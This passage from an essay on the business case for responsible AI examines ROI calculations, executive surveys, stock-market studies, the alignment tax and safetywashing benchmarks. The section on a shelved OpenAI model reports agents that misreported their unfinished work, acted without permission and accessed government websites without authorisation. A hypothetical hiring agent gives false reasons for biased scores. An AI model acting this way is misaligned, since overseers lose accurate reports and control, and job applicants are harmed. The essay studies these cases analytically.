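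Even so, Microsoft accepted some limits on the image tool. It says it changed the tool before the first launch, it let artists ask for restrictions, and its filter blocked even harmless prompts. The most likely explanation is that advocates could still influence what the product did as long as they didn't delay it. This doesn't fully explain why Microsoft didn't block living artists' names, which probably wouldn't have taken long. The company may have thought users wanted pictures in those artists' styles, but its reasons aren't on record.

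A later case at Microsoft involved outside pressure. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* (2024) reports that in March 2024 the company tightened the safeguards on the image generator in Copilot, its AI assistant, after one of its engineers warned the Federal Trade Commission about the risk of harmful images. Microsoft blocked terms including "pro choice" and "four twenty". The engineer complained about harmful content, not artists' livelihoods, and the order of events doesn't prove that the complaint caused the change. The tool was already on the market, so the new safeguards couldn't delay its launch.

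## Executives: estimating the financial return on responsible AI

In the passages that Platformer quoted, the Microsoft team warned of damage to the brand without putting a figure on it. An executive choosing between a review programme and a bigger sales team will often want a figure, usually the return on investment (ROI). ROI is a project's earnings minus its cost, divided by its cost, so a project that costs $100,000 and earns $150,000 has an ROI of 50%.

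The evidence that responsible AI brings the long-term profit advocates often promise leaders is weaker than much of the published advice to executives suggests.

### Four ways to make the money back

The most familiar financial return on responsible AI comes from avoiding losses such as fines, settlements and repairs. *The AI ethics trust engine*, an October 2025 survey report from the IBM Institute for Business Value, mentions a Berlin bank that had to pay €300,000 after an automated system rejected a credit application without the transparency the law required. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) notes that Facebook's settlement over face recognition in Illinois came to $650 million. Because losses vary so much, an advocate who says only "we could be fined" gives executives very little basis for deciding how much to spend.

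RAI can also bring in sales when customers want assurance before they buy. Fidelity Investments told IBM's researchers that its clients increasingly ask how it uses and governs AI, and that its review process lets it answer with confidence. The profit on a client's business is a return on the review process only if the client would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

The third route is reputation, which includes standing out from competitors and avoiding bad press. It may also make it easier to hire and keep staff, but it is the hardest route to price. The fourth is that something a company builds for RAI may be useful elsewhere. For example, a list of every AI model in the company, made for fairness reviews, could also help the security team find the models that need an update.

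### The IBM and Notre Dame formula

Three researchers at IBM and two at the University of Notre Dame tried to put these routes into a single calculation. Bevilacqua, Berente and colleagues (2023), in *The Return on Investment in AI Ethics*, divide the return into economic returns (more revenue, lower costs or easier access to capital), reputational returns, and capabilities. Avoided losses and extra sales both belong to the first group. Simplified a little, their formula is

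ROI = (E + R + K − C) / C

where E, R and K are the economic, reputational and capability returns, and C is the total cost. The company discounts returns that come later, because money next year is worth less than money now.

The capabilities part borrows from the theory of real options. A financial option is the right, bought for a small payment, to make a larger investment later, and a company can treat some projects the same way. It might pay for a small risk-assessment tool now, learn from it, and then decide whether to extend it to other products.

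Bevilacqua and colleagues illustrate the formula with what they call a toy example. A company with $100 million in revenue is considering a $1 million platform for managing AI risks. The European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, allowed fines of up to 6% of revenue, or $6 million here. The fine would come in the second year, so the researchers discount it by 10%, to $5.4 million. Subtracting the platform's cost leaves a gain of $4.4 million, an ROI of 440%.

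They then add favourable press coverage, which the company values at $0.5 million, or $0.45 million after the discount. This raises the ROI to 485%. The managers then notice that for another $0.3 million the platform could also save $0.5 million in software testing, or $0.45 million after the discount. The ROI falls to 385%, even though the company is $150,000 better off, because the extra spending earns a lower percentage than the original investment. An executive who chose the version with the highest ROI would turn down a profitable addition.

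The bigger problem is that the researchers assume the company will certainly pay the maximum fine without the platform and nothing with it. If the platform instead removes a 10% chance of that fine, the expected saving is $540,000 and the ROI on the original $1 million is −46%. To break even on fines alone, the platform has to reduce the chance of a maximum fine by about 18.5 percentage points.

Bevilacqua and colleagues expect a better reputation to lead eventually to more revenue. This means the company could also count the same benefit twice, by putting a value on customers' trust under R and then counting those customers' purchases under E.

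The formula is still useful as a checklist for identifying savings outside the RAI budget, but it doesn't provide the numbers to put in. Bevilacqua and colleagues call it "not backed by data" and hoped to test it later. IBM has since built a public version, the *Holistic Return on AI Ethics Framework Calculator*, and notes that a full assessment should include effects that are hard to quantify, such as the impact on society.

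### A $600,000 review programme

An invented example shows how much depends on those numbers. A software company is considering a programme of reviews that would cost $600,000 a year. It estimates that a serious AI incident would cost $20 million, and that the programme would cut the chance of one from 4% a year to 2%. The expected saving is

(0.04 − 0.02) × $20 million = $400,000

so the programme loses $200,000 a year if this is its only benefit.

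Now suppose that some hospitals will buy the company's software only if it shows them the results of independent reviews, and that these sales would add $300,000 in profit. The total benefit rises to $700,000. That is $100,000 more than the cost, for an ROI of about 17%. The $300,000 has to be profit, not revenue. If the company keeps 20 cents of every dollar of sales as profit, it needs $1.5 million in new sales to earn that amount.

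The result changes easily.

| Chance of an incident | Expected saving | Profit from added sales | Gain or loss after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 4% to 2% | $400,000 | None | −$200,000 |
| Falls from 4% to 2% | $400,000 | $300,000 | +$100,000 |
| Falls from 2% to 1% | $200,000 | $300,000 | −$100,000 |
| Falls from 6% to 3% | $600,000 | $300,000 | +$300,000 |
| Falls from 4% to 2% | $400,000 | $150,000 | −$50,000 |

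In the last row, half of the hospitals would have bought the software anyway. In the two rows before it, only the guess about the starting risk has changed, and the programme still halves that risk.

It would be very hard to find out which guess is right. Suppose somebody followed 20 similar companies for ten years. They would expect eight incidents if each company had a 4% chance of one each year, and four if the chance were 2%. If they counted six, they would have learned almost nothing, because the probability of counting six is similar at both rates (12% at the higher rate and 10% at the lower). A single company, such as James's, has even less data because it has only its own short record.

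It may be more honest to ask how much the programme would have to reduce risk to break even. It would have to cut the yearly risk by 1.5 percentage points if the hospital sales are included, and by 3 points if they are not. An executive may have a view on whether 1.5 points is plausible, even if nobody can estimate the actual reduction precisely.

The expected saving also leaves out how well the company could withstand the loss. A $20 million incident might bankrupt a small company, but one with billions in the bank could absorb it. The small company therefore has good reason to pay more than $400,000 to halve that risk, much as people pay more for house insurance than they expect to get back.

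### What executives reported in 2022

Surveys seem to get round this difficulty by asking companies what RAI has done for them. For several years the best-known figures came from a survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in the spring of 2022. It had 1,093 respondents, all at organisations with at least $100 million in annual revenue, according to Stackpole's *New report documents the business benefits of ‘responsible AI’*.

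Mills, Singer and colleagues report in *Responsible AI Is About More Than Avoiding Risk* on a survey in which about 16% of respondents worked at "RAI leaders", the companies with the most mature responsible AI (RAI) programmes. Among leaders, 48% said RAI had helped their brand stand out, compared with 14% of other companies. Leaders were also more likely to report faster innovation (43% compared with 17%) and better products and services (50% compared with 19%). The benefits took three years on average to appear, which is a long time for an executive with quarterly targets.

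These percentages come from a fairly small group. Sixteen per cent of 1,093 is about 175 people, so the 48% probably represents around 84. Stackpole also reports that 41% of leaders had seen a measurable business benefit. That is lower than the share who reported better products, so some apparently believed their products had improved without having a measurement to show it.

Mills and colleagues also found that companies which built up RAI before expanding their use of AI had nearly 30% fewer AI failures. This is closer to what an executive needs to know, but companies can report only the failures they notice. *Is Your Organization Investing Enough in Responsible AI?*, MIT Sloan Management Review's article on the following year's survey, warns that companies which spend very little may find no problems because they aren't looking. If so, the real difference could be larger than 30%.

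The survey is now more than four years old and predates ChatGPT. An advocate who quotes it in 2026 should say so.

### The surveys of 2025

IBM's 2025 survey is the most detailed of the newer ones. IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics questioned 915 executives in 18 industries and 19 countries. The researchers sorted the companies into four groups by the share of their AI budget spent on AI ethics, from 5% or less in the lowest group to 10% or more in the highest. Executives reported how much AI had changed their business unit's operating profit. In 2023, the reported change was 34% higher in the top group than in the bottom one.

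That figure compares two small changes in profit, so it doesn't mean the top group made a third more profit. IBM's chart of these changes stops at 9%. If the bottom group credited AI with a 5% rise in profit, for example, the top group would have credited it with 6.7%.

Some of the questions also invited a favourable answer. One was "What specific business benefits have you realized from your investment in AI ethics?" The most common answers were more trust (61%), a stronger reputation (57%) and less risk to reputation (54%). Another was how much various measures had "improved due to AI ethics" over the past year. Executives reported an average improvement of 22% in customer satisfaction and related scores. To answer accurately, they would have needed to know how satisfied their customers would have been without work on AI ethics, which hardly anyone could know.

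In the same survey, however, 62% of executives reported regular tension between business goals and ethical values, and 53% said their companies' AI ethics governance bodies were ineffective. IBM still says companies don't have to choose between doing AI right and doing the right AI.

Two large accounting and consulting firms also published surveys in 2025. Nearly 60% of executives told PwC (2025) that responsible AI boosts ROI and efficiency, and 55% reported better customer experience and innovation. EY argues that neglecting responsible AI is expensive, and notes that 99% of the companies it surveyed had some financial cost. But if nearly every company had such costs, companies with good responsible AI programmes had them too, so it would be more useful to know whether their costs were lower.

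When EY's survey asked executives to pick suitable controls for five AI risks, on average only 12% worldwide answered correctly, according to the press release in Outsourcing Today. Executives who struggle to match controls to risks may not be reliable judges of what the controls have achieved, which is a reason to be careful with all these answers.

### Why a correlation isn't enough

Even if the figures are accurate and companies that spend more on AI ethics do make more from AI, there are at least two ways to explain this without ethics spending causing any profit.

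One possible explanation is that profit leads to spending on responsible AI, because a company whose AI products are doing well can afford an ethics team, while one that is losing money cuts its team. Wang and colleagues heard that there is more room for responsible AI in good years, which would produce this pattern.

The other is that something else causes both. A company with years of experience in AI probably has cleaner data, better engineers and clearer lines of responsibility, which would help it both earn more from AI and run a proper ethics programme. IBM concedes much of this, even though its report promises to help resolve the debate over whether AI ethics is a business necessity. It writes that ethics spending explains only a modest part of AI's benefit and that the link most likely has to do with how mature the company's AI is.

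IBM used a more advanced method, regression, on a narrower question. It tested whether executives who said AI ethics had reduced their regulatory costs also reported a higher return on AI. They did, but each executive gave both answers, and both are opinions. An executive who is enthusiastic about the company's AI work may answer both generously.

All four sponsors stand to gain from finding that RAI pays, because BCG, EY and PwC advise companies on AI and IBM sells consulting and software for it. IBM's report advertises these services before presenting any findings. A sponsor also chooses the questions, decides which results to put first, and has little reason to publish a survey that finds RAI doesn't pay. The figures may still be accurate, and IBM is unusually open about its method, but the firms' shared interest makes their agreement weaker evidence than it appears.

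### What happens to the share price

Investors lose money if they misjudge what an incident will cost, so share prices should be a better guide than opinion. Researchers use event studies to measure that cost. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) explains that an analyst first works out how a company's shares usually move with its industry and the wider market. The analyst then predicts how the shares should have moved on the day of the news. The abnormal return is the actual movement minus this prediction. If a $50 billion company's shares fall by 3% on a day when they should have fallen by 1%, the abnormal return is −2%, a loss of about $1 billion.

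The method can underestimate the damage when the news also affects competitors. If a chatbot scandal at one company makes investors nervous about every company with a chatbot, share prices fall across the industry, and part of the damage looks like an unrelated industry-wide decline.

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. These findings support the general case for RAI. But accuracy failures had the largest effect, followed by safety, privacy and then fairness failures. Advocates who cite the study to support fairness work should expect executives to ask about that ranking.

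*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal loss of 21%, but this figure is harder to use because it covers only five American firms, and one very large loss can determine the average in a group that small.

Research on cyberattacks, which has a longer history, is a reason for caution. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* uses data from 2012 to 2022. Contrary to earlier research, it found that losses across the market as a whole were no longer statistically significant after correcting for shares' tendency to swing more widely around bad news and to move together. An earlier version, *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024), did find that data breaches and attacks on health companies were particularly damaging. Studies of AI incidents may need similar corrections.

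An executive needs to know what an incident costs and whether a review programme makes one less likely. Even a perfect event study would show only the cost, which is $20 million in the example.

### Do investors reward careful companies?

Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, come closer to this second half. They studied American companies outside the technology industry in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when investors suddenly had reason to think about both the promise and the dangers of AI. They measured how well each company managed social risks by its existing ESG score, a rating of its environmental, social and governance record.

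The worst-rated fifth of companies had abnormal returns of −2.9%, compared with about 1% for the best-rated fifth. The gap was wider among companies more exposed to AI, and it came mainly from the social part of the rating, especially privacy and data security. Most of the gap was between the worst fifth and the middle fifth, which differed by 2.3 percentage points, while average and excellent companies differed little.

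This fits the model Ceccarelli and Wang had set up, in which the chance of an incident is

p = p₀ + η × z × (1 − s)²

Here z is how heavily the company uses AI and s is how well it manages social risk, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The basic level of risk is p₀, and η is a constant. Because of the square, raising s from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the last term by 0.28 × η × z, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 reduces it by only 0.08 × η × z. A company that manages social risk poorly would gain three and a half times as much from the same improvement. The curve is the researchers' assumption, not a finding, but it suggests that the financial case is strongest for the first basic controls and weakens as a programme becomes more thorough.

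An executive could raise two objections. First, an ESG score covers far more than AI, and these companies may not have done any RAI work. Second, in 2023 and 2024, an investor who bought the worst-rated companies with high AI exposure and bet against the best-rated ones would have made about 55%. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this as the extra return that investors demand for holding riskier shares, which makes it more expensive for those companies to raise money. That interpretation is standard in finance, but an executive may notice only that the worst-rated companies' shareholders did better.

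Investors also seem to care about some AI risks and not others. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to track different types of AI risk, and found that the link between risk and share returns varied by type.

### Harm that never reaches the accounts

Publicly traded American companies have to tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. According to The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025), 72% of S&P 500 companies named AI as one of these risks in 2025, up from 12% in 2023, and 38% mentioned damage to their reputation. An advocate can look up the AI risks in their own company's annual report and ask the executive what the company is doing about them.

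Allmendinger and colleagues compared these warnings with 1,901 AI incidents, checking whether the company involved had warned investors about that kind of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. Two language models did most of the classification, and a human coder who checked samples largely agreed with the results.

For half of the incidents, the company had never mentioned the risk. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60% to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about the first kind of risk but not the second.

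The researchers think companies disclose a harm when somebody can make them pay for it. A person who suffers discrimination can complain or sue, but no particular person can sue over a less informed public. They acknowledge that they observed disclosures, not costs, so some companies may have hidden a real expense. Still, one would expect this pattern if much of the harm from AI costs the company nothing. In that case, even a careful ROI calculation will not justify preventing that harm.

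Companies have quickly become more likely to disclose the risks of discrimination and toxic content. Before 2024, they had failed to disclose the relevant risk in 85% of incidents that demeaned or stereotyped a group. Since then, the figure has been 3%. This is good news for an advocate who wants fairness on the executive's agenda, though adding a sentence to a filing takes little effort. Only 1% of all the incidents led a company to revise its warning to reflect what had happened.

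Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities could turn more of these harms into financial risks by fining companies for them. The final AI Act sets a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices. The return on RAI therefore depends partly on how willing governments are to enforce the law. That willingness can change quickly, as the retreat from fair-lending enforcement in the United States shows.

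### Better numbers from inside the company

An advocate can sometimes replace a guess with a fact, and sales records are the easiest place to start. The sales team can search them for customers who asked about bias testing or AI governance, then check which contracts required them and which deals fell through without them. In the invented example, two signed hospital contracts with a clause about independent reviews would be much more convincing than a survey.

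A company that isn't ready to review every product could introduce the reviews in stages, choosing at random which teams go first. Comparing those teams with the rest after six months would show whether the reviewed teams found more faults before launch, and how many weeks the reviews took. It probably wouldn't show a difference in the number of $20 million incidents, because they are too rare.

Insurance could help as well, because an insurer has its own money at stake when it estimates a risk. If the insurer would lower the premium in return for a review programme, the discount is a return that the finance department can check. But insurance can weaken the financial case for prevention. Suppose a policy covers $15 million of the $20 million loss. Halving the risk from 4% to 2% then saves the company only $100,000 a year directly, and the rest of the benefit goes to the insurer unless it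 lowers the premium.

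## AI safety staff: safety as part of what makes a model useful

The companies that build the most advanced AI models employ safety staff, who try to keep a model from deceiving people, acting without permission or helping someone do serious damage. Like other advocates, safety staff have to argue for time and money. A colleague who works on fairness may also need their help and have to persuade them to give it.

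AI safety staff can make the business argument that a safer model is a better product. This argument doesn't depend on guessing the chance of a $20 million incident, the kind of guess that makes many estimates for executives unreliable. Customers also notice the improvement straight away, at least in some cases.

### A model that admits its failures

Suppose an office has 100 tasks a week for an AI agent and can choose between two agents. Agent A completes 80 tasks and reliably reports which 20 it couldn't do. Agent B completes 90 but reports all 100 as done. An employee needs an hour to do a failed task by hand.

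With agent A, the employee spends 20 hours on the failures. With agent B, the employee first has to find the ten failures by checking all 100 tasks, which takes 25 hours at 15 minutes each. Redoing the ten tasks brings the total to 35 hours. Agent A, the honest one, saves 15 hours a week even though it is less capable.

If each check takes only five minutes, agent B requires a little over 18 hours and becomes the better buy. A customer who never checks will think agent B is perfect until the failures cause trouble. So the argument works best when the customer suffers from the fault and can tell which product has it.

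The argument that safety makes a model more useful works badly when the customer wants the unsafe behaviour. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack is less useful to the person planning one. Sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, may even help sales, because many people enjoy hearing that they are right.

### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the capability, time or money a developer gives up to make a model behave as intended. If a model scores 80% on a coding test before alignment training and 77% afterwards, the tax on that test is three percentage points. Someone who argues for safety on the grounds that it makes a model useful claims that the tax is small, or that it is negative because the training improves the model.

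The classic evidence comes from OpenAI's work on GPT-3, its main language model at the time. GPT-3 had learned to continue a piece of text, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers trained it further. People wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of its own answers from best to worst. A second model learned to predict those rankings, and the researchers used its predictions to score the language model's answers and train it to score higher. They called the result InstructGPT.

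The people who compared the answers preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and models with more of them cost more to run. InstructGPT did worse on some standard tests, including translation, but the researchers recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training.

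This result is very useful to an advocate, but it mostly shows that people preferred a model that followed instructions. The model was somewhat less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful and considerably more toxic when told to be toxic. The researchers found no improvement on bias, so a company could have sold a much better product that still produced the same stereotypes.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, reported something similar. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues found that small models did much worse on tests after the training, a loss known as an alignment tax, while larger ones did better on many tests. But helpfulness and harmlessness often conflicted, and a model trained too heavily to avoid harm gave evasive answers.

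In 2023 Anthropic tried to create a commercial reason for safety work through its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company would train more powerful models only once it had the safeguards for them, so solving a safety problem became a way to get the next product.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

If safer models tend to be more capable, a company may be able to raise its safety scores just by building a bigger model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how far this is true.

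They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical exam questions. A statistical method called principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of those scores on which the models differed most. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation, so the researchers used it as each model's capability score. For each safety test, they ranked the models by capability and by safety and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. With n models, and d as the difference between a model's two ranks, the usual formula when there are no ties is

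ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank the same on safety as on capability, except that the third and fourth have swapped places. Two models have each moved by one place, so the sum of squared rank differences (Σd²) is 2 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. The scale runs from −100% for opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones.

Tests of general ability agreed with one another by 67.5% on average, and the researchers counted anything below 40% as low. They reversed some scores so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

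| What the test looks for | Test | Agreement with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Not repeating common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting prompts people wrote to get round refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
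| Not echoing the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests in the study largely tracked the models' general capability. On several of these tests, a model looked safer than a rival mainly because it was more capable. On others, more capable models did worse, as they were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

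Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when someone passes off a gain in capability as a gain in safety. One of their examples is BBQ, a bias test that includes questions with clear answers as a comparison for the ambiguous questions that reveal bias. Scores on the clear questions have a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety measure.

### Where an advocate is needed least

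Companies already have a commercial reason to work on the problems near the top of the table. Customers want accurate answers that they like, and more capable models usually provide them. Safety staff who argue from usefulness should therefore persuade companies most easily on these problems, but this may achieve little, because the next model would probably have done better anyway. Resistance to misuse doesn't improve automatically as models become more capable, so somebody has to ask for it, and it is harder to describe as something customers want.

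A high agreement figure shows that capability helps, but not whether safety work helps too. Suppose a new safety method adds ten points to the score of each of the five models above. Every model is now safer, but the rankings haven't changed and the agreement is still 90%. Researchers can find out whether the method helps by comparing methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues accept this but think such comparisons are too easy to abandon once a test becomes popular and companies want a high score.

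Training like InstructGPT's is now routine, but someone had to argue for it the first time. Its wide use may be one reason capable chat models do well on tests of what people prefer.

The models in the study also date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for today's models. Some of the researchers had helped create tests they were judging, including WMDP, which the study found to be distinct from capability, and ETHICS, which it did not.

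### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead more often without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

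A customer would complain about both faults. Agent B's problem is dishonesty, and few businesses want an agent that contacts a supplier without being told to. A product manager could object to Astra without having heard of alignment.

Safety and usefulness can still conflict, though. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence helps an agent finish hard tasks, but it can also lead the agent to bypass restrictions. Some customers would have accepted that risk to get more work done.

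Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain publicly gave a broader reason than product quality, saying the company wanted its models to be safe during internal development as well as after release. The argument from usefulness can't fully explain that concern, because customers never see a model that misbehaves only during internal testing.

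Much less is known about what people said inside OpenAI. Zeff reports that researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, but not how they phrased them or whether anyone mentioned customers. The company had other reasons to be careful. A week earlier it had paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. Beaumont adds that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Fear of bad press or regulation could have mattered as much as the test results.

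Still, safety concerns stopped this launch, whereas the Microsoft team's memo about artists failed to stop one. The two cases differ in ways that would help an advocate. Astra's faults affected the people who would be paying for it, while most of the artists were not important customers. OpenAI could also compare Astra with its predecessor on the same tests and say that it had fallen short, but the engineers in the study by Ali and colleagues had to ask what the threshold was. Stopping the launch may not have set OpenAI back much, either. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to *AI #195* (2026), an issue of the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter.

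### Six weeks at Anthropic

A delay in training is harder to call useful. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so delaying it holds up everything that follows. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay is nearly half of a three-month lead.

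Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Security has an obvious business case, since anyone who steals the weights has the product. Alignment arguably has one too. After Astra, a company knows that it may spend money training a model and then decide not to sell it, so fixing the training first could save money.

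Amodei doesn't make that argument in the passage. He attributes the delay to Anthropic's wish to hold itself to a higher standard and says no incident prompted it. This public account leaves out who asked for the delay, who opposed it and what settled the matter. It also comes from a chief executive, who has far less need than most advocates to persuade somebody higher up.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also makes a business argument, describing a "Race to the Top" in which competition spreads responsible practices. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

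Safety staff at other companies can use this to make their case. "We lost three good researchers because we don't let outsiders test our models" is a claim about hiring that the recruitment team can check. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates might praise a practice to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would give the other company a false idea of how much the practice matters. A company may also become interested in a practice without adopting it.

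Amodei also acknowledges a tension. A company has more influence over its competitors when it is ahead, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field, so a delay that slows the field also reduces the company's influence. The essay says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If safety were always part of what sells a model, Anthropic would have had nothing to give up. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices and sometimes doesn't.

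### When the argument has to leave the company

Four months before Anthropic's announcement, a large group of AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,171 signatories by late July. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted a way to coordinate later and were not calling for an immediate slowdown.

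Amodei signed the statement alongside more junior staff, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. They are among the people an advocate would normally be trying to convince. According to the statement, they needed help because every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies' decision about whether to slow down for safety to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to spend six weeks on safety. Each one that does lowers a shared risk, which is worth 3 points to each company. If only one does, it loses 4 points' worth of customers to the other.

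| | B waits | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| **A carries on** | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A is one point better off if it carries on, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both carry on and get nothing, when they could have had 6 points each if both had waited. A rule that makes both companies wait would solve this, and neither would lose customers. Better advocacy inside A won't solve it, because it would be wrong to tell A's executives that waiting alone is good for business.

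Real companies have more freedom to slow down than this table suggests. Axios wrote in July that no lab could risk slowing down alone, but within months OpenAI had paused some training and Anthropic had delayed its next model. Perhaps a few weeks' delay did less harm than people feared, or the companies valued safety more than the table allows. Neither case shows that a company could hold back alone for a year. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes Amodei's November essay as a sequel to one in which he called for a slowdown in AI development. The November essay includes proposals for legislation that would bind competitors too.

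The statement doesn't record arguments inside the companies either, and its signatories' comments are personal. But employees can still cite it. For example, someone at OpenAI who wants more time for testing can point out that the company's chief scientist signed a statement saying the industry may need to buy time.

### Asking safety staff to care about fairness

P8 suggested to Wang and colleagues that an appeal to long-term benefit could win AI safety staff over to fairness. Nobody seems to have tested this, but we can work out what an advocate might say.

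Advocates can take one argument from the safetywashing study, in which Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will remain as models become more capable. Bias fits that description on several tests. The correlation between test scores and capability was 33.2% for Discrim-Eval, 28.5% for CrowS-Pairs, which tests for American stereotypes, and −37.3% for the ambiguous questions in BBQ. By this standard, bias deserves safety researchers' time more than some work already labelled as safety. Advocates have to choose the test carefully, because the correlation for Winogender, another bias test, was 75.6%.

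A specific case would probably be more persuasive. Suppose a company is about to launch an AI agent that scores job applications. A fairness specialist could write to a colleague who studies deception in models:

> We gave the hiring agent 1,000 pairs of applications that were identical except for the name, one a woman's and one a man's. It scored 60 of the pairs differently, and in 48 of those it gave the woman the lower score. Its explanations never mention names, and most cite experience, which was the same. So the agent is using something we told it to ignore, and the reason it gives is false. Could you run your deception monitor on these 60 cases? You would know in advance that the explanation is wrong, which must be rare. We also need the scores corrected before launch, and we will run the 1,000 pairs again to check.

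If names made no difference, the woman should get the lower score in about 30 of the 60 pairs, so 48 is very unlikely to be chance. The message starts from the colleague's worry that a model may hide what it is doing and offers a case where people can catch it, leaving out lawsuits and revenue. It is easy to add the long-term concern that, if employers come to rely on a few models, the same hidden preference could count against a person in one application after another, and the people it shuts out would have no way of knowing.

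A safety researcher could reasonably reply that the team is small and has to put catastrophic risks first. The advocate would then do better to ask for something limited that would help the researcher's own research, such as two days with the monitor. The advocate shouldn't suggest that a biased hiring tool leads to catastrophe, because the researcher is well placed to spot the flaw in that argument.

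Another risk is that the colleague solves only half of the problem. With more training, the agent might learn to say openly that it gave an applicant a lower score because of her name. That would make the agent more honest, and the deception researcher could consider the work done, but the applicant still wouldn't get the interview.

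## Business arguments and moral arguments compared in experiments

Advocates such as Kate avoid words like "fairness" and "ethics" because they expect those words to put people off. But P11, one of the practitioners Wang and colleagues interviewed, found that appealing to people's morals often worked.

Research on RAI doesn't settle which of them is right. Deng and colleagues found controlled experiments in only two of the 161 papers they reviewed, and the trial of stories about harm compared two kinds of story rather than a business argument with a moral one. Most of the useful evidence comes from management research on other causes, such as the environment and diversity.

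### Selling an issue to a manager

Management researchers use the term "issue selling" for employees' efforts to get managers to notice a concern and take it seriously. Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford developed the idea in their 1993 article *Selling Issues to Top Management*. Senior managers can't attend to everything, so employees, including those who advocate for responsible AI, have to decide how to describe an issue, whether to attach it to other issues, and whether to raise it in public or in private.

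Scott Sonenshein found that employees describing social issues at work tend to play up the economic side and play down the moral side, especially with listeners who have higher status or little interest in social responsibility (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2007). He also ran an experiment in which MBA students chose a social issue that mattered to them and gave their private reasons for caring about it. This let him see how far people depart from their real reasons when they make a case to somebody else.

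Sonenshein concluded that people who speak to their audience's concerns can bring about change "even in inhospitable contexts". But the fact that people tailor their arguments doesn't show that tailoring works. Employees could all be using business language because they wrongly believe that managers respond to nothing else.

### The money or the morals?

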